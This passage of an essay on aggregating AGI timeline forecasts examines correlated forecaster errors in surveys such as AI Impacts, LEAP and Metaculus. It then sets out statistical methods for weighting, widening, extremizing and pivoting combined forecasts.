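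Even the figure of 3.8 is less informative than it seems, because the weights behind it measure only trust. Eight Epoch AI staff members judged how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated, and Epoch AI averaged their answers. They weren't asked whether a forecaster added new information. If the pool had included a copy of Samotsvety's forecast under another name, the staff would have had as much reason to trust it as the original. The two together would then have had 57% of the weight, and the calculation from weights alone would have given 4.6 effective forecasts instead of 3.8, although the copy adds no information.

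### What a larger sample measures more precisely

AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers have many more respondents than the other forecasts in the pool. They put the question about every task to one group of respondents and the question about every occupation to another. Grace and colleagues give the years by which the combined forecast reaches 50%:

| Wave | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
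|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2022 survey's date for every task was originally 2059, the figure in Epoch AI's pool, but it changed after Grace and colleagues slightly revised their code and data cleaning. A fourth wave followed in 2024, and AI Impacts has presented the views of its 1,580 respondents. In October 2025, Grace's *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* still described those results as coming soon. Survey dates can therefore be old by the time people quote them, which matters when opinion moves quickly.

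The forecast date for machines being able to do every task came forward by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were about fourteen months apart. It had moved by only one year in the previous six. The researchers invited authors from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but those from the original two had very similar opinions to the full sample. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out between the surveys. Whatever the true date is, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong by at least six and a half years.

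Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 tasks in both waves, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. The expected dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, the contrast suggests that many researchers revised a general impression of AI's prospects after the same news, rather than each working out a new date from the steps required. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

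A larger sample narrows the confidence interval around a survey's date because it reduces sampling error, the difference between the respondents' average answer and the average for everyone who might have been surveyed. If every AI researcher replied, the interval would vanish, but their forecasts could still all be twenty years too late. The uncertainty about AGI itself is in the forecast curve, which in the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

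The sample can also be unrepresentative, and the resulting bias doesn't shrink as more people answer. About 15% of those contacted took part in 2023. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than the others did. Grace points out that a fully representative sample would probably give a somewhat earlier date.

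### Errors that come from the wording

In the 2023 survey, the median forecast for when AI could do every task was 34 years away when the question used fixed years and 17 years away in the other answer format. The fixed-years format produced later dates in all three waves of the survey. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

A rough way to estimate the remaining error is to treat the two formats as a random draw from the many that the surveyors could have used. Two results 17 years apart suggest that the choice of format typically moves the answer by about 12 years (17 divided by √2). Averaging two formats reduces this to about 8.5 years. Two results are very few for estimating a typical size, but the calculation shows how little the number of respondents matters. If their individual dates scatter with a standard deviation of 30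 years, the errors are:

| Respondents | Typical sampling error | Typical error from sampling and format |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 years | 9.0 years |
| 1,714 | 0.7 years | 8.5 years |
| 100,000 | 0.1 years | 8.5 years |

The middle row shows how many people answered the question about every task in 2023. On these assumptions, their average is worth about 14 independent answers, even if the question's format is their only shared source of error. If researchers also share mistaken beliefs about AI that typically make their answers wrong by 15 years, the effective number falls to about 4.

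The gap between tasks and occupations is far larger, at 69 years. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. If the two questions describe the same event, at least one of the answers is off by at least 34 years. Sampling error can't explain the gap, which was above 60 years in every wave.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they list several possible explanations. The question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations did not. Before answering about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking of difficult cases may have pushed their dates later. They may also have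 pictured physical work only when they read about occupations, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines rather than when the machines could do the work. Under some of these explanations, the two dates are estimates of different things, so the gap overstates the error.

A third calculation used respondents' estimates of how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they began working in it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 years for every task and 93 for every occupation. The first two figures are close, which mildly supports the 24-year figure over the 93-year one. However, each extrapolation covered only one area of AI, and machines could not do everything until the slowest area reached human level.

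Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations, and put the median expert's probability at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of experts ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048. They disagreed so much that few can simply have copied one published date. But large individual errors don't limit the size of the shared error, and the wording effects show that a shared error exists.

### A panel that forecasts its own verdict

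The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, the median year for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely.

The condition that AGI arrives this century makes the dates earlier than an ordinary median. If the chance of AGI this century is 80%, and the chance of it by 2050 is 50% given that condition, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to be 62.5%. Experts gave conditional probabilities of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so their unconditional median is around 2057. This is approximate because the median answers to separate questions may not come from the same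 person. Anyone who compares 2050 with an unconditional date from another source will overstate or understate the gap by several years.

The question also has an unusual resolution rule, which counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that an AI system meets the panel's definition. Each panellist therefore has to predict both the technology and the other panellists' reaction to it.

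A shared assumption about how long recognition will take can shift different forecasts by the same amount. Suppose one panellist expects AI to meet the definition in 2034 and another in 2046, and they share only the assumption that the panel will take five years to recognise it. They should answer 2039 and 2051. If the panel actually recognises AGI at once, that assumption will have made both answers five years later than they would otherwise have been. If the panel does take five years, the allowance is right for the question asked, but a reader who wants to know when the technology will exist should subtract five years from both answers.

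The blogger titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a similar problem in one of the panel's earlier questions, which another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, had noticed first. The question asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", but the organisers' report first presented the answers as the experts' own probability of rapid progress. In titotal's simplified example, someone thinks that rapid progress is 23% likely, and that a majority of the panel would report it 90% of the time if it happened and 20% of the time if it did not. That person should put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 36%. Some respondents probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, as one superforecaster admitted to doing. The organisers corrected their report.

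The organisers also had a reasonable defence of the method. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, and a panel vote provides a result to score the forecasts against. The arrival of AGI could also be disputed for years. But as titotal replied, a forecast of the panel's verdict reflects both the forecaster's view about AI and their view about the panel, and the two can't be separated unless the survey asks about both.

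Experts' and superforecasters' answers suggest that the two groups share much of their information, even though one knows AI and the other knows forecasting. When asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, they gave nearly identical distributions. Experts put 35% on level 8, which is comparable to electricity, and superforecasters put 34%. Over the previous nine months, both groups had raised the average level they expected, and the difference between their averages had shrunk from 0.36 to 0.17. They may simply have learned the same true things about AI in that time.

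The Forecasting Research Institute asked a more revealing short-term question about the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with more than seven months left in the year. All three medians therefore look too low, and by similar amounts. The groups disagreed much more about when AI would manage eight-hour tasks, with experts giving 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. Their longer-term forecasts may therefore contain more separate information, or at least more separate errors.

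### The Metaculus medians

In late October 2026, the Metaculus community median for the first "general AI system" was November 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters, and the site displayed a range of March 2028 to October 2036. For a "weakly general" system, the median was September 2027, from about 1,800 forecasters, with a range of September 2026 to November 2029. The general system must pass a robotics test as well as a conversation test.

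Epoch AI's pool used a Metaculus median of 2039, taken from 314 forecasters in October 2022. Since then, the crowd has grown sixfold to 1,900, and its median has moved more than eight years earlier. The larger crowd by itself added almost no information. If the error correlation is 0.3, 314 forecasters are equivalent to 3.31 independent ones, and 1,900 are equivalent to 3.33. If today's median is better than the 2022 one, the likely reason is four more years of evidence about AI.

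Other Metaculus questions help show what the site's users mean by AGI. They expect the world economy to be growing about 7.4% a year five years after AGI arrives, though only 35 people have answered. Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires growth of 20–30%, so someone could consistently expect AGI in Metaculus's sense in 2030 and transformative AI in Cotra's sense in 2050. Epoch AI warned that the forecasts in its review were of slightly different events. A median across such forecasts does not give a date for any one of those events.

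### Separate information or different questions

The Metaculus median is about twenty years earlier than the LEAP experts' median. If both groups were answering the same question, the gap would mean they had different evidence or interpreted it differently, and averaging the medians could be useful. If the gap comes from the questions defining different events, the average, 2040, would be too late for one event and too early for the other, even if both groups were exactly right.

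Changing the definition can easily produce a gap of that size within one population. *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey that asked people at three AI conferences when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of these tasks within 25 years, and a 50% chance that it could do 99% within 50 years, so raising the threshold by nine percentage points doubled the median forecast.

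Populations can also differ by decades when the question stays the same. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which people forecast AI progress for 2025 and also gave dates for machines that can do every task, as AI Impacts defines them. Half of them expected such machines by 2030, seventeen years before the date in the 2023 researcher survey. These comparisons hold either the population or the question roughly fixed:

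| Comparison | What differs | Gap in medians |
|---|---|---|
| Every task and every occupation (AI Impacts, 2023) | Question | 69 years |
| 90% and 99% of tasks (conference survey, 2018) | Question | 25 years |
| Fixed probabilities and fixed years (AI Impacts, 2023) | Answer format | 17 years |
| Weakly general and general AI (Metaculus, 2026) | Question | 3 years |
| AI Impacts' researchers and respondents to the survey on 2025 progress | Population and survey date | 17 years |
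| LEAP experts and superforecasters (2026) | Population | 3 years |

Either cause could account for the whole gap between Metaculus and LEAP. Each definition is stricter than the other in some ways. Metaculus requires robotics, which LEAP leaves out, while LEAP requires success in every non-physical occupation, a limit on cost and the agreement of a majority of the panel. LEAP's definition is probably harder to satisfy overall, and its date is conditional, so much of the gap probably comes from the questions, though the available figures aren't enough to determine how much.

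Even when two groups answer the same question, a gap between their forecasts may not reflect separate information. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Staff do seem to have different experience with AI. On the tasks that AI suits best, 59% of them said that it cut the time needed to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. But people who already expected rapid progress are also more likely to apply for a job at an AI company, and staff have a stake in the company's success. The survey on 2025 progress has a similar selection problem, because its respondents chose to take part. If people joined a group because they expected AGI soon, their agreement is partly a result of how the group formed.

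In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing trends as independent approaches. They argue that the consistent shift towards earlier dates across all three strengthens the signal, but add that the methods share significant limitations. This agreement does make it less likely that the shift was a quirk of one survey or website, and the shift also appears under several definitions of AGI. But researchers, Metaculus users and modellers had all seen the same AI systems, and Metaculus users can read the computing-trend models. If those systems made AGI look closer than it is, all three approaches would have shifted towards earlier dates.

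Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. This is a good reason to think that individual errors are large and that ρ is well below 1. The formula for groups of forecasters shows roughly how much separate populations could add. Suppose three very large populations each have an error correlation of 0.5 between their members. One population alone is equivalent to 2 independent forecasts. Together, the three are equivalent to 2.7 if the correlation between members of different populations is 0.3, and 4.3 if it is 0.1. To get even that benefit from the researcher survey, LEAP and Metaculus, an analyst would have to convert their dates to a single definition of AGI, and any error in the conversion would be a new shared error.

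## Reweighting forecasts and widening the range

After converting published dates to one definition of AGI, an analyst still has to decide how to combine them and how much to trust the result. They can account for shared sources without asking the forecasters anything new. The simplest correction keeps the average date and changes only the uncertainty around it.

### Widening the range

Suppose 100 forecasts average 2050, and each forecaster is typically off by ten years. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of 1 year. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 7.1 years. With normally distributed errors, the true date has an 80% chance of falling between 2049 and 2051 if the forecasters are independent, and between 2041 and 2059 if they are correlated.

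In practice, nobody tells the analyst how wrong each forecaster typically is. The natural estimate is the standard deviation of the forecasts, but that leaves out any shared error. At a correlation of 0.5, forecasters who are each typically off by ten years give dates with a standard deviation of only about seven. If the analyst observes a standard deviation of d among n forecasts, the standard error of their average is

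d × √{[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / [n(1 − ρ)]}

For 100 forecasts with an observed standard deviation of ten years, this gives 1 year at ρ = 0 and 10 years at ρ = 0.5. The second figure is larger than the 7.1 years above because, if correlated forecasts still differ from one another by ten years, the individual forecasts must typically be off by about fourteen years.

A correction of this kind has helped in at least one business problem. Gaba's *Question the Consensus of Experts* describes a test in which a newsvendor uses expert forecasts to decide how much stock to order before knowing demand. Many existing methods were overconfident. A method that allowed for correlation between the experts and required estimating only one number led to more cautious orders and raised expected profits, in some cases by more than 20%.

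The formula applies to ranges that an analyst builds from single dates. Some surveys instead average the forecasters' whole probability curves, and that average doesn't get narrower as more people answer. If a thousand people submit the same curve, the average is that same curve, so correlation between forecasters is no reason to widen it. The averaged curve can still be too narrow if the forecasters have all overlooked the same source of error. If the curve has a standard deviation of 15 years, and the analyst thinks everyone has ignored an independent error with a standard deviation of about 10 years, the corrected standard deviation is √(15² + 10²), or about 18 years.

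### Weighting by source

Widening the range doesn't help much if one popular source has pulled the average towards its own date. Suppose 20 forecasters rely on one model and say 2032, 3 rely on a different model and say 2045, and 2 rely on historical comparisons and say 2060. The average across all 25 forecasters is 2035.8, but weighting the three groups equally moves it to 2045.7.

The better choice depends on how closely errors are correlated within each group. If all 25 people are equally accurate, and errors in different groups are unrelated, the most precise average weights each group by its effective number of forecasts:

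| Correlation within groups | Weight on the 20 who say 2032 | Average date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 2035.8 |
| 0.1 | 61% | 2039.4 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 2044.0 |
| 1 | 33% | 2045.7 |

Giving each group one vote is exactly right only if all members of a group make the same error, but it is a good approximation when the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Weighting every forecaster equally is a poor approximation even when that correlation is 0.1.

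The principle behind this is to count evidence rather than opinions. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, give the example of Ahmed, who has seen a coin land heads 30 times in 100 tosses, and Beatrice, who has seen 3 heads in 10. Both put the chance of heads at 0.3. Together they have seen 33 heads in 110 tosses if they watched different ones, but only 30 in 100 if Beatrice's tosses were among Ahmed's. Averaging their estimates gives 0.3 in both cases and doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

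The example also shows that giving each group one vote is crude. Ahmed has ten times as much evidence as Beatrice, so equal votes would waste much of what Ahmed knows. Ideally, an analyst would weight each group by the quality of its evidence, but the analyst can't judge that from the forecasts alone. For cases where the analyst can't see the evidence, Babic and colleagues offer their method as a standard for judging which combinations are reasonable, rather than as a procedure to follow.

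Grouping the forecasters also takes judgement. An analyst might decide that the forecasters who said 2045 and 2060 share a sceptical view of recent benchmarks, and merge them into a group of five with an average of 2051. That leaves two groups, whose average is 2041.5, four years earlier than before. Someone who wants a particular date can probably find a defensible grouping that produces it, so fixing the groups before calculating anything is safer.

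Voting by group can also give fringe views too much weight. If one more person invents a method and forecasts 2150, the average by head moves from 2035.8 to 2040.2, while the average by group jumps from 2045.7 to 2071.8. It is easy to make a forecast that differs from the others, and the difference doesn't make it accurate. The analyst could require some evidence of a group's competence before giving it a full vote, or take the median of the groups, which in this case would be 2052.5.

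The largest group may be largest because its model is right, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Good models attract users, and some of the 20 may have examined the alternatives and rejected them. If the analyst thinks the popular model's typical error is half that of each of the other two sources, the model should get four times the weight of each, which gives a combined forecast of 2038.8. But a model can become popular because it came first or its authors explained it well. Many specialists once worked from Cotra's biological anchors report, and its assumed rate of algorithmic progress was far too low. The number of people who use a model is weaker evidence for it than the number who have checked it, and published forecasts seldom report the two separately.

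### Weights from the full covariance matrix

Groups are a rough way to describe who shares errors with whom. A covariance matrix, written Σ, describes it completely. It is a table with each forecaster's error variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair everywhere else. If the forecasts are unbiased, the weights that give their average the smallest possible error variance are

w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

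where 1 is a column of ones and the bottom of the fraction makes the weights add up to one. According to Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the weights for two forecasts in 1969, and Paul Newbold and Granger extended them to more in 1974. Robert Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* derives a combined forecast of the same form from a model in which the errors have a joint normal distribution.

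For two forecasters with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the weight on forecaster 1 is

(σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If the typical errors are 1 and 2 and the correlation is 0.8, this is 2.4/1.8. The more accurate forecaster gets a weight of 1.33, and the other gets −0.33. The table shows how the weights depend on the correlation, and what happens to the combined date if the more accurate forecaster says 2040 and the other says 2050:

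| ρ | Weight on the more accurate forecaster | Weight on the other | Combined date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2042.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2040.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 2036.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.57 | −0.57 | 2034.3 |

The combined date can be earlier than both forecasts because the two forecasters usually err in the same direction, and the less accurate one usually errs by more. If that forecaster's date is ten years later than the other's, both dates are probably too late. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, show that the less accurate forecast's weight turns negative once the correlation exceeds the smaller typical error divided by the larger, which is 0.5 here. If the analyst knows that ρ is 0.8, the combined forecast has a typical error of 0.89, compared with 1 for the better forecaster alone and 1.43 for a simple average.

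However, analysts have to estimate these numbers, and small mistakes can change the weights enormously. Suppose two forecasters have an error correlation of 0.95, and one says 2035 and the other 2045. The combined date is 2031 if the typical error of the forecaster who says 2045 is 10% larger, and 2049 if the other forecaster's is 10% larger. With only a short track record, an analyst could easily misjudge whose typical error is larger. For 25 forecasters, the analyst would also need to estimate 300 correlations.

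The four models of US economic growth that Clemen and Winkler studied show what this costs. They estimated the weights from the 20 previous quarters, then tested the combined forecasts on later ones. These are mean squared errors for forecasts of nominal GNP growth:

| Method | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 18.2 | 47.9 |
| Weights by accuracy, ignoring correlations | 18.4 | 50.9 |
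| Full covariance weights | 25.3 | 76.5 |
| Full covariance weights, with the result kept inside the range of the forecasts | 22.1 | 69.6 |

The full covariance weights had a larger mean squared error than the simple average in seven of eight comparisons across nominal and real GNP. Economists call this pattern the forecast combination puzzle, because weights that use more information should in theory do better. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reviews the main explanation, that estimated weights can be further from the best weights than equal weights are. The gain from using the best weights is also often small, so estimation error can easily cancel it.

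### Shrinkage and rules for few data

Statisticians often handle unstable weights by shrinkage, which pulls them partway towards equality. *Flexible global forecast combinations* (2022) describes a version equivalent to adding the same number to every forecaster's variance. In the example with errors of 1 and 2, adding 1 to both variances changes the weights from 1.33 and −0.33 to 0.89 and 0.11. Adding 4 gives 0.65 and 0.35, and very large additions give almost equal weights. Clemen and Winkler got a similar effect by combining past errors with a prior belief that the forecasters were interchangeable, and this method was among the best in their study.

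Another option, proposed in *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data*, is to estimate each expert's skill separately but use the same error correlation for every pair of experts, which leaves fewer quantities to estimate. This rule did better than alternative methods on economic and experimental forecasts with short histories.

More ambitious methods can improve accuracy when forecasters have a longer track record. Radchenko and colleagues used the data to set how negative a weight may be, instead of replacing every negative weight with zero. On the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, this improved on equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment. Forecasts of AGI have no such track record, so every entry in their covariance matrix would be a guess.

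An analyst can still use a rough idea of the covariance matrix to check whether a simple average is reasonable. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* ties equal weights to a condition on that matrix, which the 2026 paper calls the Golden Criterion. Each forecaster's variance plus their covariances with everyone else must add up to the same total for every forecaster. The 25 forecasters in three groups fail this test. With a correlation of 0.5 within groups, the total is 10.5 for someone in the group of twenty and 1.5 for someone in the group of two. The analyst can see this difference from a list of who uses which model, without estimating 300 correlations.

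For AGI timelines, it therefore seems best to use rough, nonnegative group weights and let ρ determine the width of the range. A wrong estimate of ρ then makes the range too wide or too narrow, but it can't move the central date before or after every forecast.

### Extremizing an averaged probability

Forecasters who answer "Will AGI arrive by 2035?" give probabilities rather than dates, and some researchers think averages of probabilities are not extreme enough. These researchers recommend extremizing, which usually means pushing the average away from 50% and towards 0% or 100%.

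*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, by Jonathan Baron and colleagues, explains why. Probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors near either end tend to push the average towards the middle. Taking the median avoids this problem but not the second one, which is that each forecaster stays cautious because they know they have seen only part of the evidence. The group has seen more, so its forecast should be less cautious than its members' forecasts.

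How much to extremize a combined forecast depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) shows that the best method changes gradually from averaging, when everyone has the same evidence, to something like adding up votes, when everyone has different evidence. The paper suggests that teams of superforecasters need little or no extremizing because their members are well informed and work together.

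Suppose everyone starts with a probability of 0.3, and five forecasters each move to 0.6 after looking at some evidence. Each forecaster's odds have gone from 3:7 to 3:2, so the evidence each one saw multiplied the odds by 3.5.

- If all five saw the same evidence, it counts once, and the answer is 0.6.
- If each saw separate evidence, the odds are 3/7 × 3.5⁵, or about 225 to 1, and the answer is 0.996.
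- If their evidence is worth two separate pieces, the odds are 3/7 × 3.5², or 5.25 to 1, and the answer is 0.84.

The calculation assumes that all five forecasters started from 0.3, that each is well calibrated, that their evidence is equally strong, and that separate pieces of evidence are independent given the true answer. If the evidence is partly shared, 3.5 is raised to the effective number of forecasters. For five forecasters, an effective number of two corresponds to ρ = 0.375. Using the effective number this way is exact if the logarithm of the factor by which each person's evidence multiplies the odds is normally distributed, with the same variance whichever answer is true.

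The ρ in this calculation is the correlation between the forecasters' evidence, given the true answer. The correlation between errors in the forecasters' stated probabilities can be high even when their evidence is completely separate, so an analyst who used that correlation as ρ would extremize far too little.

The starting probability matters as much as the overlap. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue that an average should move away from the forecasters' common starting point rather than from 50%. In Phoenix, where it rains on about one day in ten, a 40% forecast of rain is already a bold one. The next table keeps all five forecasts at 0.6 and changes only the starting probability:

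| Starting probability | Same evidence | Worth two pieces | Five separate pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.03 |

In the last row, all five forecasters found evidence against the event, so combining their evidence lowers the probability. Pushing the average away from 50% would have raised the probability. Lichtendahl and colleagues also find that the average should be extremized less when forecasters share evidence, and that it's sometimes best to move it back towards the starting point.

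Extremizing has a good record on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, report that a one-parameter extremizing method beat several common aggregation methods on 69 geopolitical events with over 1,300 forecasters. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, tested several methods on 899 resolved Metaculus questions. Averaging the log odds gave a Brier score of 0.116, where lower is better. Extremizing away from 50% improved this to 0.111, and extremizing away from 36%, the share of questions that had resolved yes, improved it to 0.106. Nobody knew the 36% in advance, so the last result somewhat overstates how well the method would have done in practice.

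Sevilla took the amount of extremizing from theoretical work by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden. For large groups, their rule multiplies the distance from the starting point, measured in log odds, by about 1.73. In the case above, this is equivalent to treating any large crowd as 1.73 independent forecasters, and it gives 0.79. They chose this factor to get the best worst-case performance, assuming each extra forecaster adds less information than the one before. Neyman cautioned that the right factor should ultimately come from data, and suspected that analysts should extremize less when forecasts are close together, because the forecasters then probably share more of their evidence.

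A factor that worked in the past may also stop working. Metaculus forecasts were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a factor fitted to the early years would later have been too large. Treating forecasters as fully independent is the opposite mistake. *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates* (Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf, 2026) compared ways of combining 85 people's answers to 180 questions. Methods that assumed independence were overconfident, and a model that allowed for correlation did better.

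For AGI, there is no agreed starting probability and no set of similar resolved questions from which to estimate the extremizing factor. One reader of Sevilla's post suggested starting from a community's earlier forecast of the same question. That would work for "AGI by 2035?", but most of what has changed forecasters' minds since last year is news they have all read, so their information would overlap heavily and the forecast should be extremized only slightly. An analyst who extremizes an AGI forecast anyway should state the starting probability and effective number they assumed, because the result can depend more on those two choices than on the forecasts.

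### A sensitivity table

An analyst who publishes an average should at least show how the uncertainty around it changes with ρ. This table does so for 100 forecasts with an average of 2050 and an observed standard deviation of ten years, assuming no bias and normally distributed errors:

| ρ | Effective number | Standard error of the average | 80% range | Chance of AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
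| 0 | 100 | 1.0 years | 2049–2051 | Almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 3.5 years | 2046–2054 | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 6.6 years | 2042–2058 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 10.0 years | 2037–2063 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 15.3 years | 2030–2070 | 26% |

The average date is 2050 in every row, but the chance of AGI by 2040 rises from almost nothing to about one in four, and the chance that it arrives after 2060 rises by the same amount. Above ρ = 0.7, the range begins to include years that have already passed. In that case, the analyst should repeat the calculation with the logarithm of the wait until AGI, which keeps every date in the future.

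## Asking forecasters what they share

An analyst who has only the forecasts must choose ρ largely by judgement. The forecasters know what they have read, whom they trust and what they expect other people to say, so the analyst could survey them about these things. In the best-tested question of this kind, each person predicts everyone else's answer.

### Guessing the group's average

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, ask each person for an estimate and for a guess at the average of the others' estimates. People have some idea of which evidence everyone has seen, so their guesses reflect that evidence more than their estimates do. The difference between the average guess and the average estimate shows which way the shared evidence shifts the crowd's estimate, and the method, called pivoting, adjusts the combined estimate in the opposite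 direction.

Suppose a large crowd has read a report that forecasts 2035. Each person gives the report 60% of the weight and their own private evidence 40%. The private evidence points to about 2030 for a third of the crowd, 2045 for another third and 2060 for the rest. When people guess the others' average estimate, they assume that the others also give the report 60%. They can't see the others' private evidence, but they expect it to scatter around the true date, and their best guess of the true date is their own estimate.

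| Private evidence | Estimate | Guess at the others' average |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2033 | 2034.2 |
| 2045 | 2039 | 2036.6 |
| 2060 | 2045 | 2039.0 |
| **Average: 2045** | **2039** | **2036.6** |

With hundreds of separate pieces of private evidence, the report should count as only one more, so the best combined date is close to 2045. The simple average is six years earlier because it counts the report once for every forecaster.

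Let s be the report's date, w the weight on private evidence, θ the average date that the private evidence points to, f̄ the average estimate and ḡ the average guess. Then

f̄ = (1 − w)s + wθ

ḡ = (1 − w)s + wf̄

Subtracting the second line from the first gives f̄ − ḡ = w(θ − f̄), and therefore

θ = f̄ + (f̄ − ḡ)/w

In the example this is 2039 + 2.4/0.4, or 2045. But the analyst doesn't know w, and underestimating it can move the date much too far. Palley and Soll's cautious version, the minimal pivot, sets w to 1, which gives 2f̄ − ḡ, or 2041.4. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes doubling the correction to 3f̄ − 2ḡ, which gives 2043.8. This neutral pivot overshoots if w is above one half, but in a large crowd that fits the model it is never further from θ than the simple average.

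Palley and Soll tested pivoting on biased coins. Participants saw a sample of flips, then predicted the number of heads in 100 new flips and the average of the other predictions. Everyone saw the same first sample, and some or all participants also saw extra flips. Rilling gives the root mean squared errors, in heads per 100 flips:

| Who saw extra flips | Simple average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
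|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, each a different sample | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Some people, each a different sample | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Some people, all the same sample | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

When 49 people estimated the prices of pictured groceries, the minimal pivot reduced the error by about 7% and the neutral pivot by 13%.

The last row of the table is probably the closest to AI timelines. Specialists often have evidence that the public lacks, but they share much of it with each other, as when they all read the same METR report. In that row, pivoting reduced the error by only 8%, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

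Participants' estimates and guesses also tended towards 50 heads. Palley and Soll think some people assumed that coins are fair, and the minimal pivot helped least with the most biased coins. Forecasters might make a similar assumption about AGI, such as a hunch about how long new technologies usually take.

More seriously, pivoting estimates the average of the private evidence, which can also be wrong. If AGI arrives in 2035 and the report was right, the minimal pivot moves the example's average from four years too late to more than six years too late.

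Later tests are favourable, though they concern similar tasks. Rilling compared the methods on twelve datasets, including Palley and Soll's own, in which people judged coins, prices, calories, trivia and basketball games. The neutral pivot beat the simple average on all twelve. In nine of them, the correction that would have worked best was more than twice the minimal pivot. Peker (2022), in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, instead uses the same two answers to find the share of people whose guess of the average was too high, then picks the estimate that the same share of estimates exceed. In large samples from the coin data, this method's error was typically about 7% smaller than the minimal pivot's.

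### Surprisingly popular answers

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a related rule for choosing between answers. People were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expected nearly everyone to agree. The minority who knew that the capital is Harrisburg said no and expected to be outnumbered, so "no" got more votes than people had predicted on average. The rule picks this "surprisingly popular" answer, which is correct here.

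Prelec and colleagues explain the logic with two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. People know both percentages but not which world they live in, so their predictions average between 60% and 90%. If 60% actually say yes, that is lower than predicted, which shows that Philadelphia is not the capital. A majority vote would have given "yes" in both worlds.

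On "Will AGI arrive by 2035?", the rule would choose "no" if 60% of forecasters answered yes but they had predicted, on average, that 70% would.

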